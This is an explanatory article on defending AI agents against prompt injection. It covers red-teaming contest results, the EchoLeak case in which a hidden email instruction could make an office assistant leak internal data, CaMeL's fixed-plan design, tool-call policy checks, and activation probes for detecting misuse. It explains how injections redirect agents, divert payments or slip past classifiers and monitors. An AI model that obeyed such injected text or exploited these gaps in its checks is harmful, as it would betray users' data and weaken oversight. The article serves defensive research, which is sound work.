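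Attacks also transferred mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the attacks selected from those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus 4.5. A benchmark built mainly from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. This is another reason to distrust guardrails' scores on fixed collections of attacks.

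Dziemian and colleagues caution that these rates don't measure how often attacks occur in real use. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would have to find out or guess. But they had only a single turn, so they couldn't build up to the harmful action over a longer exchange. The contest scored each model as a whole and didn't isolate what any separate filter contributed. Many of the researchers work for companies whose models were in the contest, although participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

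Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week bounty programme for prompt injections against agents in the form customers use.

### Injection rates with and without safeguards

Attacks from these contests now form a benchmark that Anthropic uses in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 covers 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose the attacks because they worked against many models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

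| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

These rates are low, and they fell quickly between models released only months apart. They also come from attacks written against other models. Anthropic reports results only for models that weren't in the contests, because models that participants had targeted tend to do worse. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the table doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would do against an attacker who had studied it.

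Gray Swan tested the Claude models without a prompt-injection filter, so the rates don't measure how well such a filter works. The models' ordinary filters were on, and in some scenarios the cybersecurity filter handed the task to Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from the models' training, though the switch to Opus 4.8 contributed an unknown amount.

VentureBeat reported attack success rates with and without safeguards from an earlier Anthropic system card, published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards.

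The safeguards clearly helped, but they left a persistent attacker with better than even odds. Success also depended heavily on the task. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would almost guarantee one, so some situations in the test must have been much harder to attack than others. The difference between the 57.1% and Fable 5.1's 1.0% can't be attributed to progress, because the tests used different attacks and different numbers of attempts.

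In many of its products, Anthropic now runs probes that inspect tool call results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In its programming product, a separate classifier can also block dangerous actions. An attacker would then have to get past both the probes and the classifier.

### A leak from an office assistant

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which businesses were already using. Copilot answers employees' questions by drawing on their email and documents. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions, which Copilot might later retrieve while answering an unrelated question. The instructions could then make Copilot send internal information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

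The researchers' email got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections of this type. The attack also had to get past protections that limited where Copilot could send data, so the classifier's failure alone wouldn't have caused the leak. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that it had affected no customers.

EchoLeak and the Fable 5 bypass both became known because researchers reported them, and neither case shows how often such attacks get through. Nobody outside the companies knows how many emails with hidden instructions reach office assistants in an ordinary month, or what share of them the filters stop. When a filter blocks an injection, the user may get a normal answer and have no reason to suspect an attack.

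The public record on guardrails therefore consists mostly of the attacks they missed, because those become news, while the attacks they stopped go largely uncounted. The record on RASP has the opposite gap, because vendors publish the attacks their products blocked and rarely learn of the ones they missed. Anthropic's figure for how often Fable 5 switches models doesn't show how many attacks its filters stop, because it combines real attacks with false alarms. The company keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and reduce false positives, so it could estimate how many real attacks and how many false alarms its filters flag. Estimating how many attacks they miss would require people to review a sample of the traffic that the filters let through.

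## Experiments with checks on an agent's actions

In the EchoLeak attack, Microsoft's classifier let the hostile email through, but nothing could leak until Copilot sent data outside the company. Most injections against agents likewise do no damage until the agent acts on them by sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file. Each of these actions is a tool call with a name and arguments, so an ordinary program can inspect it before it runs, much as RASP inspects a query before the database runs it. In tests, the strictest defences of this kind stop almost every injection, but they also prevent the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks.

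### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains how the system extends his earlier proposal, in which one language model plans the work and another reads untrusted text.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. An attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to send the file to a stranger. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

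1. A planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and emails it.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. To extract the name and address, it calls a second model, which has no tools. The answers go into variables whose contents the planning model never receives.
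3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything that comes from the notes inherits their label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Here, the policy allows emails only to trusted addresses.

The attacker's line can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before anything read the notes. But the line can make the second model return the stranger's address as Bob's. Willison's original design would then have sent the file to the stranger. In CaMeL, the label shows that the address came from the notes, so the policy blocks the email unless the user approves it.

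CaMeL can do this without recognising the attack. It would also stop an email to Bob's real address if the address came from the notes and wasn't on the trusted list. The labels are a form of taint tracking, which defences against SQL injection also use. SQL's grammar determines what marked text may do, whereas somebody has to write that rule for CaMeL. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that writing and maintaining policies is a burden on users. They also warn that people who are constantly asked for approval may tire and start to approve everything.

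### The price of a fixed plan

Most tests of these defences use AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024 that simulates banking, travel booking, office work and the messaging service Slack. It hides injections in the results that tools return to the agent. Researchers measure how often the agent does what the attacker wants, and how many harmless tasks it completes when there is no attack.

The table shows results for the language model GPT-4o from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). Its figures for CaMeL come from the original CaMeL paper.

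| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| Classifier that looks for injections in tool results | 8.0% | 41.5% |
| Tool filter: a model selects the tools a task needs in advance | 6.8% | 73.1% |
| Sanitizer: a model rewrites tool results without injections | 0.0% | 74.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 53.6% |

CaMeL completed about a third fewer harmless tasks than the undefended agent. It also used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

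Later tests found larger drops in task completion. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL completed 40.4% of harmless tasks with its policies switched on, compared with 87.0% for the same agent undefended. In *SecureClaw* (2026), it completed 29 of 97. The figures probably differ partly because the tests used different models and adaptations of CaMeL. Both tests confirm that few attacks succeed against it, with 0.4% succeeding in *Kairos* and none in *SecureClaw*.

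Much of the loss comes from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with policy checks on. TypeGuard, which has similar policies, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without them and 8 with them. Its developers observed that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". For example, an agent that pays a bill has to take the payee and the amount from the bill, which is outside data. *The LLMbda Calculus* proposes a system, Randori, that lets a developer declare some outside values acceptable for a particular purpose. Randori completes about twice as many tasks as CaMeL but gives up some security.

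The fixed plan also creates extra work. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by reading it. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, CaMeL's planning model has to write code for handling the output before any output exists, so developers must describe the format of every tool's results in advance, which is a modest, one-time job. The overhead is greater when the agent controls a computer through its screen. On 17 such tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured 456,105 output tokens with CaMeL and 13,120 without it, although the agent with CaMeL had up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase.

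In the table, the sanitizer matches CaMeL's zero and completes more tasks, but AgentDojo's standard attacks are too weak to show that CaMeL's fixed plan isn't worthwhile. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote more deceptive injections and had a language model refine them using feedback from the defence, 30% succeeded against the sanitizer on the Slack tasks. They didn't run these attacks on CaMeL. Better wording might still fool CaMeL's second model, but it couldn't add a tool call to a program that already exists. The fixed plan therefore explains CaMeL's zero regardless of which attacks the benchmark contains, and the sanitizer's zero has no such explanation.

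### Limiting what outside text can do

CaMeL is an example of a broader approach. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose restricting each agent so that untrusted text it has read can't trigger any harmful action, and they describe six ways to do this.

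| Pattern | Restriction on the agent | Remaining risk or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Developers must define every action in advance |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | An injection can still change the text of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | An injection can change the answer for its own document |
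| Dual LLM | The planning model can refer to outside data but not read it | An injection can tamper with text that the second model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes its plan as a program, as in CaMeL | An injection can still change the text of a planned email |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The prompt still determines the earlier action |

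The best choice depends on the task. An assistant that tidies a user's files might commit to only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive. Under map-reduce, a separate copy of the model would read each file and return only its category, so a file containing an injection could at worst end up in the wrong folder. Some tasks can't be divided this way, though. For instance, a database assistant often needs to look at its results to decide whether they answer the question.

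*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that lets a little more information through. One model reads the outside text but cannot control actions. To the model that acts, it can pass only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list written by the developer, none of which can contain an instruction. The rule resembles Ray and Ligatti's definition of SQL injection, under which outsiders may supply finished values but no code.

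They built three agents on this principle and compared each with an undefended version.

| Agent | Information passed on | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Meeting scheduling | Proposed times, chosen from fixed slots | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | Type of bug, likely difficulty of the fix, and the files and lines concerned | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

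The restriction did not reduce agents' success where a few values could replace the text, but the bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often, probably because the explanation in a bug report often matters and the acting model never receives it. The developers also needed considerable testing to decide which values this agent should pass on. As Red Hat points out, each application needs its own design, so a platform can't simply supply the defence. RASP vendors have an easier job with SQL injection because one rule works for every customer.

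The shopping agent's scores can still be wrong, even though they are only numbers, because a fake review can earn a high score without containing any instruction. The agent uses the median score, so one such review has little effect, but a seller who wrote most of the reviews could control the result. Jacob and colleagues treat this as deception rather than prompt injection and leave it out of their guarantee. David C's recruitment software would have the same weakness, since a hidden line in a CV could still raise the score.

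In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) compared the protection gained from separating agents with that gained from cleaning up the text they read. They collected 649 injections that had worked against a single agent on OpenClaw, an open-source platform. When one agent read the email and another, with different tools, took the actions, two of the 649 still worked. When the only defence was converting the content to a structured format, which removed its persuasive wording, 92 worked. With both measures, none did. The attacks were not adapted to the defences, but the difference is large enough to suggest that limiting an agent's powers matters more than cleaning up the text it reads.

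### Rules for individual tool calls

A less disruptive approach lets the agent work as usual and checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent, for example, restricts which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. In *Kairos*, it reduced the attack success rate from 28.3% to 5.4%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 87.0% to 82.1%. In *SecureClaw*, Progent completed 59 of 97 harmless tasks, twice as many as CaMeL. Developers who accept a few successful attacks can therefore avoid most of the drop in completed tasks that CaMeL causes.

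Even a crude rule about which tools an agent may use helps. With the tool filter in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' table, a model reads the user's request and lists the relevant tools before the agent starts. An agent summarising a web page then can't make a payment, even if the page contains an instruction to make one. The filter let through about as many attacks as the injection classifier, but the agent completed far more harmless tasks when using the filter. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) concludes that such a list captures much of the benefit of more detailed rules. The model that writes the list can make mistakes, but an injection can't influence it because it hasn't read any outside text.

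*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves the enforcement into the kernel, the core of an operating system. The researchers ran AgentDojo's agent on the seL4 kernel and gave it access only to selected functions. Attack success fell from 48% to 7%. The model received the same list of functions in both conditions, so the improvement came from the kernel blocking calls, not from a change in what the model tried to do.

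*NOMOS* (2026) translates an organisation's written policy into checks that run before every tool call. Without the checks, attackers succeeded in 44% to 47% of AgentDojo's banking tests and 59% to 71% of its Slack tests, depending on the model. With them, no malicious action that AgentDojo counts as a successful attack ran in either set of tests. In the travel tests, one such action ran with one model and two with the other.

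These results support the prediction that action checks could recover some of RASP's precision where someone can write a policy. But even with Progent, the share of harmless tasks completed fell by about five percentage points, whereas Datadog's RASP rejected only 0.6% of ordinary requests in Yang and colleagues' test.

### Harm that the rules permit

A rule about tool calls has no effect on text that is harmful in itself. A jailbroken chatbot can explain how to make a weapon without calling any tool. CaMeL does not prevent this either, because it is designed for honest users and takes its plan from their requests.

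Some prompt injections aim only to change what the agent writes. In *NOMOS*, AgentDojo scored 10.5% of the Slack attacks on one model as successful, although no malicious tool call ran. AgentDojo sometimes counts an attempted call as a success, but other attacks needed no call at all. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) discounts an attack only when the policy has blocked every tool call that would serve the attacker's goal, so attacks on the output alone still count as successes, which is fairer to the user.

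A permitted action can also contain a false statement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A fixed plan ensures that the email goes to the boss, but an injection in the calendar can change what the email says. A checker would have to know the real schedule to detect the change.

Permitted actions can be harmful in other ways. In the banking tests in *NOMOS*, injections diverted payments to payees the user already knew. In nine office tests, the agent deleted something on the attacker's orders. Under AgentDojo's scoring, none of these were successful attacks, so an attacker can do harm even when the reported success rate is near zero.

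*Bounded Agents* (2026) suggests how common this problem is. The researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as if the attacker had complete control, rather than relying on injections to fool the model. In 609 cases across AgentDojo's four settings, 18 attacks succeeded despite the rules. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, such as changing a scheduled payment when the user had asked for that kind of change. In the other four, the policy lacked a rule about a particular combination of actions.

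A missing rule is the closest parallel to RASP's blind spot for access control. In one of the travel tests in *NOMOS*, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The written policy didn't forbid this. As with the request for invoice 8, the checker could inspect the whole operation but had no rule against it.

Agents have one advantage over the invoice application because the user's request describes what should happen. A request to summarise emails doesn't require a payment, so a tool filter can block payments even if nobody has written a policy about them. The request is less helpful for deciding who should receive an email or how much to pay. *ActGov* (2026) notes that policy checks have particular trouble with tasks where the agent must take the target of an action from the same outside text that contains the injection. The gap is therefore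 mostly in the arguments of a tool call rather than the choice of tool.

Developers can fill this gap by asking the user to approve doubtful actions. This is reasonable for an occasional payment, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it is awkward through a voice assistant. Even an attentive user could miss confidential data hidden in an email as invisible characters.

### Detectors inside the model

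The probe in Anthropic's weapons filter runs inside the model, much as a RASP agent runs inside an application. Its input is the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that probes often detect deception and high-stakes conversations earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read text.

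However, activations have no grammar like SQL's that could define an attack, so somebody has to collect examples, decide which are harmful and train the probe to tell them apart. Activations also contain no information that the model never received. An authorised security tester and an intruder can make the same request and both claim to have permission. A probe may be able to detect that the model represents the claim as doubtful, but it can't show whether the claim is true.

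In the most detailed recent test, the definition of harmful use came from a written cybersecurity policy. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection. They divided about 52,000 conversations into passages, and a language model labelled more than a million of them by answering a series of questions about the policy. Under this policy, writing a fix for a flaw is always harmless, stealing passwords is always harmful, and scanning a network depends on the purpose. The probe learned to reproduce these labels from Beam's activations.

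The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of conversations with no harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text and received the same policy, detected 72.7% of harmful passages. In one example, a user presented destroying a company's billing records as routine work after a contract ended. The probe flagged both the request and the model's response, while Kimi K3 flagged neither.

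The 93.1% measures agreement with the labelling model, which had several attempts at each passage, whereas Kimi K3 had one. The test also excluded passages on which the labelling model couldn't reach a clear answer. These were probably the cases where the policy was hardest to apply, so the probe may do worse on a full range of traffic.

Results on other data were mixed. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary programming sessions, a much lower rate than in the main test, but text classifiers that judged whole sessions flagged even fewer. On short, isolated requests, the probe detected 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 did about as well, with 75.5% and 2.9%. The probe's advantage therefore seems to be in finding the harmful part of a long session, which its developers trained it to do.

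Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, generated by an automated attacker from Gray Swan, the company that runs the public injection contests. The share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

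The probe would be practical to run on live traffic. In a test with 64 simultaneous users, it reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own. The larger figure is close to the 5% of throughput that Meituan lost to its RASP agent. However, Alfano and colleagues don't report how many real attacks the probe has caught in use. Anthropic's trial on real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues reported, measured how often the system raised an alarm but not how many attacks it missed.

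Extending the probe to biological weapons would require a new policy, new training data and new tests. Users of *Undercurrent* (2026), a software package for running probes on live models, also have to define what each probe should detect. The package can collect activations from many simultaneous requests and stop a response midway, but users have to supply their own trained probes.

Demand for such monitoring is likely to grow. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which may make it harder to catch bad behaviour from text alone. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
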